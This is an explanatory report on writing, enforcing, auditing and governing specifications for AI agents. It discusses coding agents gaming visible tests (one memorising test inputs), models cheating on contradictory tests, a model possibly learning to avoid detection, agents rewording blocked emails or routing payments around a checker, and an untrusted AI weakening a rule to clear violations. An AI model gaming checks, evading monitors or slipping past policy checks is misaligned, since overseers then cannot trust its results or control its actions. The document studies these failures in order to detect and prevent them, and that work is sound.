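An agent can't easily tailor its work to a check it has never seen. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a written specification and visible tests for 30 systems, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features separately. Hidden tests combined those features without adding requirements, so a correct program would pass both. For a database, a visible test might group some rows, and a hidden one might join two tables and then group the result.

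Nearly all the agents' programs did well on the visible tests, but many failed the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates tended to grow with system size. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, though the fit was loose. Letting agents keep revising their programs didn't reliably close the gap.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, which is too strong. Weaker models had larger gaps, and a model that can't get a database's features to work together will fail the hidden tests even if it doesn't game the visible ones. Some cases were clearly deliberate, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. The gap is still worrying for a company that relies on visible tests, whatever its cause.

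The warehouse could use hidden checks too. Each month, a clerk could pick 100 customers at random and phone them to confirm their addresses. If 2% of the addresses were false, the sample would contain at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Even if the agent knew about the calls, it wouldn't know which customers the clerk would phone, so it couldn't get only those addresses right.

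Hidden checks lose their value if developers use them repeatedly to choose between agents. Suppose a check misses 5% of gamed results, and a developer discards each version that fails and tries another. If every version is gaming and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes even though it is gaming is 64%.

### Independent specifications and surprising successes

Using several specifications makes gaming harder if they miss different gamed results. If two checks each miss 10% of gamed results independently, both miss only 1%. The second check adds nothing if it misses the same results as the first. All three warehouse clauses have this problem because they get their list of customers from the same table. One comparison with the billing system would help more than adding ten clauses about the table. If the company built both systems from the same faulty address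 file, even that comparison isn't fully independent, and returned mail would be a better check.

People can also investigate successes that seem too good. A model that completes a task far beyond its usual range might have improved or found a shortcut. Impossible tasks are useful for detecting shortcuts because every success on them is suspicious. The warehouse team could give the agent two source files that disagree about a customer's date of birth, with nothing to show which is right, and see whether it reports the problem or invents an answer.

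Reviewing every success by hand is slow, and automatic review misses a lot of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues used language models as reviewers, the models detected 86–89% of cheating on the short problems but only 42–65% on the software projects. Reviewers would have less to catch if agents had an acceptable way to report failure. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the projects with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. A specification that accepts "I could not load these 40 records, and here is why" is likely to lead to fewer invented records than one that accepts only a complete table.

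A drop in detected misbehavior can be hard to interpret. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. METR says it might become more concerned if a later model showed much less misbehavior, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

### Why proof doesn't prevent gaming

A proof shows more conclusively than any set of tests that a system obeys a rule, but it doesn't improve the rule. As *VerusEval* (2026) points out, every program satisfies a specification whose output condition is always true or whose input condition can never hold.

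*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that a language model wrote together with their proofs. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted stated no condition on the result. The verifier had checked other properties, such as whether the programs terminate. The published method that Vempaty and colleagues reproduced never asked the model for a condition on the result, so the omission wasn't gaming. Even so, it shows that a high verification rate can be weak evidence that programs return correct results.

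They then required every program to refer to a separately written specification, using a system of their own. Of the programs that met this requirement and passed the verifier, 11.5% on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools were correct, the likely reason is a weak or mistaken specification. A model that wrote both a program and its specification could make this worse by choosing a specification that is easy to prove.

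Locking the specification prevents a model from changing it, but the model can still exploit weaknesses already in it. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. They blocked attempts to replace a condition with one that is always true. In a manual review of successful results, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak, and for some of these the models had supplied trivial programs. Bursuc and colleagues rightly call these solutions correct. The models received only the formal text, so they had no information about any further requirements.

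### Publishing the rules or keeping them secret

Both showing an agent its specification and hiding it have drawbacks. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but made models worse at the original, honest tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance but left some cheating. They recommend hiding tests or making them read-only where feasible. The warehouse agent would have a similar problem if its specification were hidden, since it can't keep address history properly unless someone tells it that history matters.

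Cryptographers generally favour openness. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which Kumar and Jha list among the field's foundations, a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and a leaked design is much harder to replace than a key. Openness also lets outsiders find faults before an attacker does. If a company keeps its specification secret, outsiders such as other teams can't check for conflicts with its rules, and customers can't object to them.

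The analogy is incomplete because a secret key protects a published cipher, and a published specification may have no equivalent. Anyone who reads the original warehouse clauses carefully can find the empty table. This is the best argument for secrecy, and banks have long kept their fraud-detection thresholds confidential for the same reason.

But secrecy gives less protection when an agent can try things and see what happens. If a bank's hidden limit is a whole number of dollars up to $10,000, an agent that learns whether each request succeeded can find it in 14 attempts by halving the range each time. Limits on retries would slow this down. An agent can also exploit a hole in a rule it hasn't read, as the warehouse agent would if training had rewarded it for any table that passed.

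It makes more sense to publish the rules and keep the individual test cases secret. The clerk's list of 100 customers then works rather like a key, because the company can easily replace it every month. Zhao and colleagues did this for their coding tasks, with a complete public specification and hidden tests that added no requirements.

Secret test cases can be wrong, though, and outsiders can't correct them without seeing them. For example, the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified still rejected correct solutions after expert review. A company can let an independent auditor inspect the current cases, and it can publish old cases when it replaces them. But by the time a faulty case is published, it may already have led the company to reject an honest agent and keep one that guessed what the test would accept.

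## Can each decision be traced to a version of the specification?

When a check rejects an honest agent or passes a dishonest one, someone has to find out which rule the checker applied before correcting it. Traceability, the fifth of Kumar and Jha's properties, is meant to make this possible. Most companies that run agents keep logs, but Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that most of these logs can't show what the agent did, whether it followed policy, and who was responsible.

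### From a blocked payment to its approver

Suppose a travel agent has committed $850 of a traveller's $1,000 budget and tries to charge another $200 for a hotel. The checker blocks the charge, and the traveller complains. A usable record of the decision might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Charge $200 for a hotel, 12 March, 14:02 |
| Inputs the clause read | Committed charges $850, budget $1,000 |
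| Clause | Spending limit |
| Specification | Travel booking, version 7 |
| Fingerprint | 9f2c…e1 |
| Verdict | Blocked |
| Responsible authority | Finance director |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that a program computes from the full text of the specification. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows how to write a second text with the same hash.

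An investigator retrieves version 7 from the company's repository, computes its hash and compares it with the one in the log. If they differ, somebody has probably edited version 7 without giving it a new number. If they match, she can check the charge against the clause again. The charge would have brought the total to $1,050, so the clause did forbid it. The repository also shows that the finance director approved version 7 on 2 February, so she knows whom to ask about the limit.

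Suppose the traveller then shows that her manager raised her budget to $1,500 on 10 March. According to the log, the checker was still using $1,000 two days later, so the fault is in the budget data and version 7 doesn't need to change. Nobody could have found this from the version number alone, because the company stores budgets outside the specification. If a clause relies on a classifier, the record also needs the classifier's version and score. Otherwise nobody can explain why the same sentence passed once and failed the next time, as happened in Jinno's test.

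The fingerprint has to come from the specification the checker loaded. If a server fails to update, it may enforce version 6 while its settings file lists version 7, and a log that copies the number from the settings file will be wrong.

Published designs leave out some of these fields. Kumar and Jha ask for the version, the clause and the authority. Their hospital specification names an authority, but their travel specification does not, so an investigator could not get from the clause to an approver. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes an architecture for enforcing rules on agents. Its sample trace format includes the action, the rules evaluated and the people and agents behind the request, but not the version of the specification. Its "authority" field refers to the agent's permission to act, not to the person responsible for the rule.

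### What the attribution proposition proves

Kumar and Jha support traceability with a formal proposition. A specification is traceable if the audit record of every decision contains the specification's version identifier. It is governable, as the proof uses the term, if that identifier leads to a stored text and a responsible authority. The proposition states that both properties together are necessary and sufficient for people to attribute any incident to the specification that authorised it or failed to forbid it.

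The proof of the first half consists of two lookups:

A(d) → v(F) → Fᵥ

Traceability guarantees that each decision's record identifies a version of the specification, and governability guarantees that the identifier can be used to find that version's text. Kumar and Jha also argue that both properties are necessary. Without traceability, at least one record has no identifier to look up. If governability fails, a record may have an identifier whose text can't be found, for example because nobody kept the old version.

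They acknowledge that the proof follows immediately from the definitions. The first half of the result could hardly be false, since they define the two properties as the success of the two lookups. The result still suggests a practical test, in which a company picks 50 log entries at random and counts how often an employee can get from the entry to the text and its owner.

The second half of the proposition is too strong. If one record in a million lacks an identifier, the specification fails traceability, but the company can still attribute the other 999,999 decisions. It may also be able to attribute the last one from the date of the payment, for example if the payment was made between February and April and version 7 was the only version in force then. The proof includes an exception for such outside evidence, but the proposition omits it. Dates are less useful when several versions run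 at once, such as when a company tries version 8 on a tenth of its users.

More importantly, tracing an incident to a version doesn't identify its cause. Suppose the agent overspends while version 7 is in force. The limit in the specification may have been too high, the budget data may have been out of date, the checker may have had a bug, or the hotel may have charged more than the payment tool reported. The log leads to version 7 in all four cases, but revising the limit is the right response only in the first. Kumar and Jha are inconsistent here. They say that a review may confirm the decision, revise the specification or discover a bug, but they also describe an incident as "evidence that the specification needs revision" rather than a bug in the runtime.

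### Harm that no clause forbade

No clause prohibited the financial firm's assistant from drafting the email that told a client to wire money to an attacker, so a log of refusals would omit it. The company therefore has to record permitted actions too, as Kumar and Jha's design does.

The log entry for the email would cite the assistant's permission to draft emails. An investigator could read that version of the specification and see that it had no clause about news items. If the entry also listed the sources the assistant had read, she could search for other emails based on the same news item. This may be the most urgent use of the log, because other clients may have received the same advice.

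A record of a permitted action should list every clause that the checker evaluated. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the action satisfied a spending limit, for example, or the checker never tested it. The record should also include earlier attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or reworded the email to get around the policy.

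Some actions never reach the checker, such as a payment the agent makes through a web browser. To find these, the company has to compare its log with a record that somebody else keeps. If a charge on the card statement has no matching log entry, either the agent went around the checker or a log entry was lost.

### Checking the log by program

Besanson has written a program that compares a trace with a specification in four passes:

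1. It works out which rules applied to each action and checks that the trace contains a result for each.
2. It checks that the system evaluated each rule at a suitable point, for example that it tested a hard limit before or during the action.
3. Where an action triggered a rule, it checks that the system responded as the specification requires.
4. It checks that a valid chain of people and agents authorised the action.

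Checking |T| actions against |C| rules takes O(|T|·|C|) time, which grows at most in proportion to the product, as long as each rule takes a bounded time to check. Ten million actions and 20 rules would require 200 million comparisons, which would take a little over three minutes at a million per second. Besanson reports no measured times.

None of the four passes recomputes the checker's verdicts. If a bug made the checker record a total of $1,050 as within a $1,000 limit, the trace would pass, because it contains a result for the spending limit and no violation that required a response. Besanson ran the program on traces from 50 simulations of a purchasing agent, each with 1,000 orders, and found no discrepancies. This shows that the software is consistent with itself, but it is weak evidence that the program would catch faults in someone else's system, because the traces came from Besanson's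 own. A company should add a fifth pass that recomputes each verdict from the recorded inputs.

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes a monitor whose verdicts auditors can recompute. The monitor enforces four rules from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An agent must have consent where the law requires it, use data only for declared purposes, use no more data than it needs, and not disclose a person's data after an erasure request. In one example, a shopper claims to have already consented to marketing, but the monitor blocks the marketing email because it accepts consent only from the application's own opt-in mechanism. The monitor logs the rule, the event's position in the trace, the type of data and the verdict. A separate audit trace keeps every event the monitor observed, including those it allowed.

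The researchers wrote the same rules in three languages. The live monitor uses the Python version, auditors can rerun the version in Rego (Open Policy Agent's language) on a stored trace, and the temporal-logic version serves as a formal reference. The Python and temporal-logic versions found the same violations at the same points in 400 of 400 generated traces, and the Python and Rego versions did so in 720 of 720.

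This is good evidence that the three versions encode the same rules. If the traces were a random sample, 400 agreements would put the rate of disagreement below about 0.75% with 95% confidence, and 720 would put it below about 0.42%. But one team wrote all three versions, so all three could contain the same misreading of the law. The rules also depend on a separate program that labels each event with the kinds of personal data it contains. When Kahani and colleagues made the monitor miss 10% of these labels at random, the monitor missed up to 12% of the violations in a category. An auditor who reruns the rules on a trace with missing labels will repeat the monitor's mistake, and can find it only by checking the original messages.

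A log can also lack a field needed to check a rule. Nian and colleagues prove that if no relevant record contains a required field, nobody can decide from the log whether the system obeyed the rule, however many entries it has. For example, an auditor can't check the travel agent's 60-second confirmation rule if the log contains the time of each confirmation but not of each request. The company can avoid this problem by listing the fields that each clause depends on and comparing the list with the log format before the agent starts work.

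### Protecting the log from changes

A log is weak evidence if the people it could embarrass can edit it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can change entries undetected. The second is an append-only log, which prevents entries from being deleted or reordered. The third links the entries in a hash chain, and the fourth adds digital signatures, which outsiders can verify.

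In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the i-th record and H is the hash function. If somebody changes the entry for the hotel charge, its hash and all later hashes change. An auditor who has kept a later hash from the original chain can detect the change by recomputing the chain. If nobody outside the company has kept a hash, an insider can alter the entry and recompute the hashes from that point on. Signatures stop anyone without the private key from doing this, but a company that holds its own key can still sign a false history.

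The simplest remedy is to send the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour. With a common hash function, the hash is only 32 bytes and reveals practically nothing about the records. A company can also run the logger on a machine whose processor prevents administrators from accessing the signing key. Neither measure helps if the checker's original entry was false.

These protections need not slow an agent down much. Aegis, a tool by some of the same researchers as *Auditable Agents*, checks each tool call before it runs and produces signed, hash-chained records. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Kahani and colleagues report a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, but that covers only evaluating the rules, while the figure for Aegis includes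 a network round trip. Both teams measured their own software. Aegis records only which agent made a call, not the whole chain of agents that delegated the task.

If the entire log is missing, an auditor may still be able to recover some of what happened. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly biases each agent's word choice according to a secret key, so that an auditor can later identify which agent wrote a passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21–24%. The method can't recover which clause the checker applied.

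### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only books travel would not normally be in this class. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

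These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 12 doesn't mention clauses or versions of a specification. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which must record the period of use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A bank could therefore probably comply with Article 12 without recording which rule led its agent to refuse a loan. Besanson argues that detailed traces can support the Act's duties on documentation and monitoring, but warns that a system with a clean trace can still break the law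 if its rules encode a misinterpretation of it.

### Storage, privacy and too many records

The cost of storage is a weak objection. Ten million decisions a day at 1 kB each come to 10 GB a day, or about 26 TB over seven years, the retention period in Kumar and Jha's hospital specification. A few large hard disks can hold that. If each record included 100 kB of documents the agent had read, the total would be about 2.6 petabytes. The company could instead store each document once and put its hash in the records, but it would have to keep the document for as long as the records that refer to it.

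Privacy is a harder problem. Kahani and colleagues' monitor prevents an agent from disclosing a customer's address after an erasure request, but the audit trace keeps the blocked event. The GDPR has exceptions to erasure, for example where another law requires the data, but a company can't assume that one covers its whole log. Deleting a record would also break the hash chain. A company could instead encrypt each customer's records under a separate key, build the chain from the encrypted records, and destroy the key when the customer asks for erasure. Auditors could still verify the chain, but nobody could recheck the decisions about that customer. Nian and colleagues also suggest redaction and selective recording, but say they haven't established which methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

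Reading ten million records a day, at ten seconds each, would take about 3,500 people working eight-hour days, so programs have to do most of the checking. Version numbers help them select the records that people should read. If version 7 blocked 0.1% of payments and version 8 blocks 2%, someone should check a sample of the new refusals to find out whether the change was intended.

A company that spends money on blocking bad actions still needs records because, as Nian and colleagues argue, someone has to be able to explain a blocked action and reconstruct an allowed one. Blocking matters more for preventing immediate harm. In Besanson's simulation, a system that only audited orders afterwards let through about 27 large orders without the required approval in every 1,000.

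### Refusals learned in training

A model may also decline a request because of its training, before it calls any tool. Suppose a traveller asks for a hotel near a protest and the model refuses to search for one. No checker made a decision, so there is no clause to cite. The company can log the versions of the model and of the constitution used to train it, but it cannot look up which sentence of the constitution, if any, led to the refusal.

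The company can ask the model for a reason, but the answer is more text from the same model and may not describe the actual cause. A better method is to remove the mention of the protest and repeat the request several times, since the model's answers vary. If the model then usually complies, the mention probably caused the refusal. This takes far more work than looking up a clause, so a company that expects to have to explain a particular kind of refusal should put the rule for it in the checker, even if the model already follows that rule.

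## Who may change a specification, and how does it last?

Governability means that each specification has an owner and a process for changing it, which are meant to prevent hasty edits. Suppose a log shows that version 7 of a specification blocked a payment it should have allowed. If anyone with access to the file may write version 8, an engineer in a hurry can delete the clause that blocked the payment.

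Kumar and Jha believe that AI deployments usually have no rules for who may change a specification or how it lasts. They say the typical specification is a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) that individual engineers edit ad hoc, without the review that a change to a production database would get. This is their informed impression, as they have left a systematic survey to a later paper.

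### The clinical-dosing specification

The specification for the hospital's dosing agent ends with three lines about governance. The clinical safety committee owns the specification, the medical director and the head of information security must both sign each new version, and audit records must be kept for seven years. The lines refer to offices rather than people, so approvals can continue after someone resigns.

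The example still leaves some changes ungoverned. Each dose must cite approved pharmacology texts from the collection's edition of the last quarter of 2025 or later. Because of the words "or later", a new edition takes effect without either signature, so whoever edits the collection can change which doses the agent may suggest while the specification stays at version 3.

Retention has a similar gap, because the example sets a seven-year period for audit records but doesn't mention old versions of the specification. Suppose version 3 is in use from January 2026 to December 2028. If the hospital deletes each version seven years after writing it, version 3 is deleted in January 2033, but the record of a decision made in December 2028 is kept until December 2035 and refers to the deleted text. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, avoids this by requiring security documentation to be kept for six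 years from the date it was created or last in effect, whichever is later.

The example also has no procedure for retiring a clause, although Kumar and Jha ask for one, and none for urgent changes when the medical director is away.

### Tightening and loosening

Approvers need to know what a change does, and a solver can compare two versions of a specification as it compares two sets of Cedar policies. The change is a tightening if the old version already allowed everything the new one allows. Any other change loosens something. With φ and φ′ for the old and new formulas, the solver searches for a behaviour that satisfies

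φ′ and not φ

When someone changes a specification from φ to φ′, a solver can search for cases that the change newly allows, which are those that satisfy "φ′ and not φ". If the solver finds one, the approvers can look at it and decide whether to allow it. If none exists, the change only tightens or rewords the specification. Searching for "φ and not φ′" finds cases that the change newly forbids.

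The table applies this to the hospital's rule that a dose needs at least one citation from a 2025 or later edition.

| Change to the rule | Newly allowed | Newly forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Require two citations | Nothing | A dose with one 2025 citation |
| Accept 2024 editions | A dose with one 2024 citation | Nothing |
| Require two citations and accept 2024 editions | A dose with two 2024 citations | A dose with one 2025 citation |

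Only the first change is a tightening, and it could still hurt a patient. Suppose only one approved text covers the antidote to a rare poison. The agent could suggest a dose by citing that text under the old rule but not under the new one, so the doctor has to look up the dose by hand while the patient gets worse. The solver would correctly classify the change as a tightening, because the test only concerns what the agent may do. By the same test, a specification that forbids everything is a tightening of every other specification.

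A hospital can catch some of these problems by running the new version on last year's records. If 40 of 9,000 suggestions had only one citation, a pharmacist can read all 40 in an afternoon. But those 40 won't include the antidote if nobody was poisoned last year, so the pharmacist should also review the solver's examples of newly forbidden doses.

The solver compares formulas, so it does not detect changes in the data or models behind them. Adding a poor text to the approved collection loosens the rule without changing its wording. Replacing a classifier can loosen a rule for some inputs and tighten it for others. A solver may also run out of time on complicated rules, in which case the safe course is to treat the change as a loosening.

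The approval a change needs can then depend on its classification. For example, the hospital could let one on-call pharmacist tighten a rule for 72 hours, after which the change lapses unless the committee confirms it. Any loosening would require both signatures.

### Revisions proposed by an untrusted AI

An AI system could also propose the changes. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) studies rules of the form "when A happens, B must follow within a certain time, in at least a given share of cases". On a hospital ward, A could be an alarm for low blood oxygen and B a documented intervention. If staffing or equipment changes, the monitor may start to report violations every day. The reports don't show whether the rule is out of date or care has got worse, and an AI that was free to rewrite the rule could eliminate the violations by weakening it.

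Lanotte therefore separates the AI that proposes revisions from a governor, an ordinary program that decides whether to adopt them. The designer divides the rule into protected and adaptable parts:

trigger = protected trigger or adaptable trigger

response = protected response and adaptable response

The "or" prevents a revision from removing a protected alarm from the rule, and the "and" prevents it from letting a response count without the protected part. A revision may replace at most one adaptable part, and may change the time window and required success rate within limits the designer has set.

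A revision that meets these conditions still needs evidence. The governor monitors the proposed rule alongside the current one and counts only alarms that occur after it selects the proposal, because the AI may have chosen a rule that happens to fit the past.

The counterexample behind the title shows why an overall success rate is not enough evidence. Suppose 1% of alarms are protected because they are critical, and the ward responds in time to every ordinary alarm and to no critical one. The overall success rate is

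0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 99%

If the rule requires 90%, a governor that checks only this figure will eventually approve the revision. The protected wording remains intact, but every critical alarm goes unanswered.

Lanotte's remedy is a second test on the protected alarms alone. For each group, the governor computes a lower bound on the success rate. After q outcomes with an observed rate of p̂, the bound is

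L = p̂ − √( ln(1/δ_q) / 2q ), with δ_q = 6δ / (π²q²)

and the governor adopts the revision only if both bounds reach their required rates. The δ_q add up to δ over all values of q, so the governor can check after every alarm and keep the total risk of a false bound within δ. This matters because repeated checking defeats an ordinary test. In a simulation with a true success rate of 89.9%, just below the requirement, an unadjusted test approved the revision in 190 of 1,000 runs, and Lanotte's bound approved it in none.

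The governor can also divide the permitted risk among successive revisions, giving each half as much as the one before. Lanotte proves that this keeps the probability of ever adopting a revision whose true average success rate, over the cases used as evidence, was below a requirement within the total permitted risk. The result holds however bad the AI's proposals are, but the proof allows only one proposal for each version of the rule.

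In the experiments, a model trained to predict overall success proposed the revisions without seeing the success rate on protected alarms. When all protected responses failed and protected alarms made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the total, the overall test approved the revision in all 200 runs at each level, while the double test approved it in none. A longer simulation covered 100 histories with repeated revisions. In 27 of them, the overall test adopted at least one revision while protected success was too low, and the double test did so in none.

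Another experiment used 30,000 simulated hospital alarms. The proposed revision extended the longest permitted delay from three time units to eight. Under the new rule, 95.3% of all alarms had a timely response, but only 60.8% of critical ones did. The revision passed the overall test after 3,321 alarms but never passed the double test.

However, even the double test measures only whether the ward meets the new rule, not whether the rule is good enough. Extending the permitted delay can only raise the success rate, so a looser rule is easier to certify. If eight time units are too long for a patient short of oxygen, only the designer's limits on the window can prevent the change. Lanotte allows revisions in either direction within those limits, so a hospital would also need a person to approve any loosening.

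Evidence about rare events is slow to collect. With the settings in one of Lanotte's examples, the governor needs 928 protected alarms without a failure. If 1% of alarms are protected, that takes about 92,800 alarms, or five years on a ward with 50 a day. The double test also approved none of 100 revisions within the simulated period when the true success rate on protected alarms was 92%, above the required 90%. A certificate does not cover later alarms, because conditions can change the day after the governor adopts the rule.

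Lanotte also specifies that if a rule changes between an alarm and the response, the version in force at the time of the alarm applies. For example, if a nurse has eight minutes to respond when the alarm occurs and responds after six, she isn't late, even if the limit was cut to three minutes in the meantime.

### Policy Cards and temporary exceptions

For changes that people make, *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) offers a standard file format. A Policy Card lists what an agent may do, must refuse and must refer to a person. It also covers logging, performance limits and the approval of changes. A validator rejects cards with missing or unknown fields. It also checks some relations between fields, such as whether a card expires after it takes effect and whether the company keeps logs at least as long as the interval between reviews.

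These checks can't show that the policy is sensible. The card for a bank's payments agent passes because it requires logs to be kept for 90 days and a review every 14 days, but if a customer complains after four months, the relevant logs will already have been deleted.

The rules that Mavračić prints from the same card also overlap. One allows small, low-risk payments to known payees. Another forbids payments with a warning flag for "mule" accounts, which criminals use to move stolen money. A small payment can meet both conditions. Mavračić leaves a formal semantics to future work, so the paper doesn't settle which rule takes precedence, though an enforcement program could give the prohibition priority. A £500 payment to a new payee meets none of the printed conditions if nothing else about it is suspicious.

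Every change creates a new numbered version that needs its own approval. Software can list the altered lines, so a reviewer can easily see, for example, that a limit has risen from £2,000 to £5,000. But a solver can't classify a change as a tightening or a loosening until someone has defined what the rules mean together.

The format's best feature is its treatment of exceptions. Each one needs an approver, a reason and a time limit. In the card for an agent that sorts patients by urgency, a remote clinic can get a 12-hour exception if two people approve it and someone records a callback reference. The normal rule returns automatically when the time is up. This is safer than editing the rule, because busy people tend to leave temporary edits in place.

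A time limit on an exception helps only if it is short and people don't renew the exception automatically. The format accepts any whole number of years, so an exception could last for 99 years. A clinic could also renew a 12-hour exception 60 times in a month. A company should therefore set a maximum length and count renewals, because repeated renewals suggest that the rule itself needs to change.

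### Rechecking the evidence after each change

The evidence that a system is safe can go out of date even if nobody changes its specification. Engineers collect such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes keeping this argument as a graph that software updates automatically. Each node is a claim about a particular file or model, identified by its hash, with a measured value and a link to the test results. When a component changes, the software rechecks only the claims that depend on it. If the result violates the deployment policy, the software blocks the release.

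Zhao illustrates this with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with an accuracy score of 95%, and the team adds 2,000 with a score of 80%. The software computes the new score as a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 92%

The new collection would pass a policy that required 90%, but someone who asks only about the new topics would get answers from documents that score 80%. Lanotte's counterexample has the same problem, and a separate requirement for each important topic would help here too.

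In the same example, a monitor finds that the chatbot's error rate has risen from 2% to 5% after deployment, and the software restores the previous version because the rate is above 4%. Zhao suggests that users have started asking about topics the documents don't cover well. In that case the previous version probably has the same gap, so restoring it may not help. Automatic rollback works best when the latest change caused the problem.

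Zhao presents one illustrative case, which doesn't show how well the method works in a real company. The automatic recheck is still useful because people who approve a change often don't know which earlier test results it invalidates.

### Law written as code

Governments have maintained machine-executable rules for much longer than AI companies have. The French tax authority computes income tax with a program written in its own language, whose compiler dates from 1990. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2021) reports that the program had become increasingly hard to maintain and that staff used workarounds to implement recent changes in the law. Parliament had a clear procedure for changing the law throughout, so the difficulty was in updating the code to match.

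Catala, a programming language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced in 2021, is meant to make it easier to update code when the law changes. Lawyers and programmers work together to write the code for each passage of a statute next to its text, so when parliament amends a paragraph, they can see which code to revise. Catala also lets them write a general rule followed by exceptions, as statutes do. For example, US law lets people exclude up to $250,000 of the profit on selling their home from taxable income, and up to $500,000 for many married couples. In Catala, the second figure is an exception to the first, so if lawmakers change it, the code for the general rule can stay the same. While translating the rules on French family benefits, the researchers found a bug in the government's own implementation.

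A hospital could use the same layout and put each formal clause beside the passage of the dosing guideline it implements. It would also have to decide which prevails if they disagree. In *Legislation as Code for New Zealand* (2021), Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes argue that code should be treated as an interpretation of the law, not as the law itself. The same approach seems right for the hospital, because otherwise a programmer's typing error could become medical policy. Even with this rule, the checker would enforce an error until someone corrected it, so clinicians need a quick way to challenge its decisions.

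### Revisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has published its Model Spec in dated versions since May 2024, and later added a public record of changes, so anyone can see which sentences it added or removed between versions. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023, mostly as a list of separate principles, and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer document in which it explains its reasoning. A line-by-line comparison of those two would mark almost everything as changed. In both cases, readers can find the differences in wording but have to guess how they affect the model, because no solver can compare the behaviour that two prose documents allow.

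A public history shows who changed a document and when, but not whether its owner had the right to make the change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Under the previous version, the board had to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company then dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

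The new version loosened the pledge by allowing the company to continue in situations where it had promised to stop, although it also added duties to publish safety plans and risk reports. The main argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones ahead. But the pledge mattered most when keeping it would be expensive, and the company that released itself from the pledge benefits commercially from continuing. People outside the company who had relied on the pledge had no vote on the change.

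Even if every signature was valid, that wouldn't settle the dispute, which is partly about whether the company should be able to release itself at all. The change could satisfy governability in Kumar and Jha's sense either way. The stewardship Ammann wants would require more, but it is still a research aim.

### Slow approvals, captured owners and old values

The most practical objection to this process is that it takes too long. Zhao argues that certification over several years can't work for teams that release new models every week or even every day. This is a good reason not to repeat the whole process for each model, but many clauses don't depend on the model. A spending limit at the payment tool can stay the same when the company replaces the agent. Clauses that use a classifier or assume a certain kind of attacker need to be reviewed again when the agent changes, because a more capable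 agent may find ways around them. Fast approval for changes that tighten the specification also helps, since most emergencies call for blocking something.

An owner may also change the rules for its own convenience. If the hospital judges its safety committee by how many suggestions the agent makes, the committee has a reason to loosen the citation rule a little every year. Each change might look harmless, so the approvers should compare a new version with both the previous one and the one from three years ago. A second signature helps only if the signer's incentives differ from the owner's. The head of information security could reasonably sign changes to rules about data leaks, but has no special knowledge of doses.

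Protecting rules from their owners creates the opposite danger, that nobody can correct a bad rule. In Lanotte's system, no revision can ever change the protected parts, and if the designer protects too much, almost no revision is possible. Article V of the US Constitution, for example, prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would affect the clause protecting the slave trade. Instead of making the protected parts permanent, it would be safer to set a fixed date for reviewing them and a more demanding procedure for changing them than for changing other clauses.

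Specifications can also lose their owners. A hospital merger might abolish the clinical safety committee, leaving nobody to approve version 4, and staff start working around version 3. An organization can reduce this risk by naming a successor for each owner and checking once a year that the owner still exists. It should also record why it adopted each clause and why it rejected other proposals. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to preserve abandoned attempts as well as successful ones, which would help a new owner understand why an awkward rule is still there.

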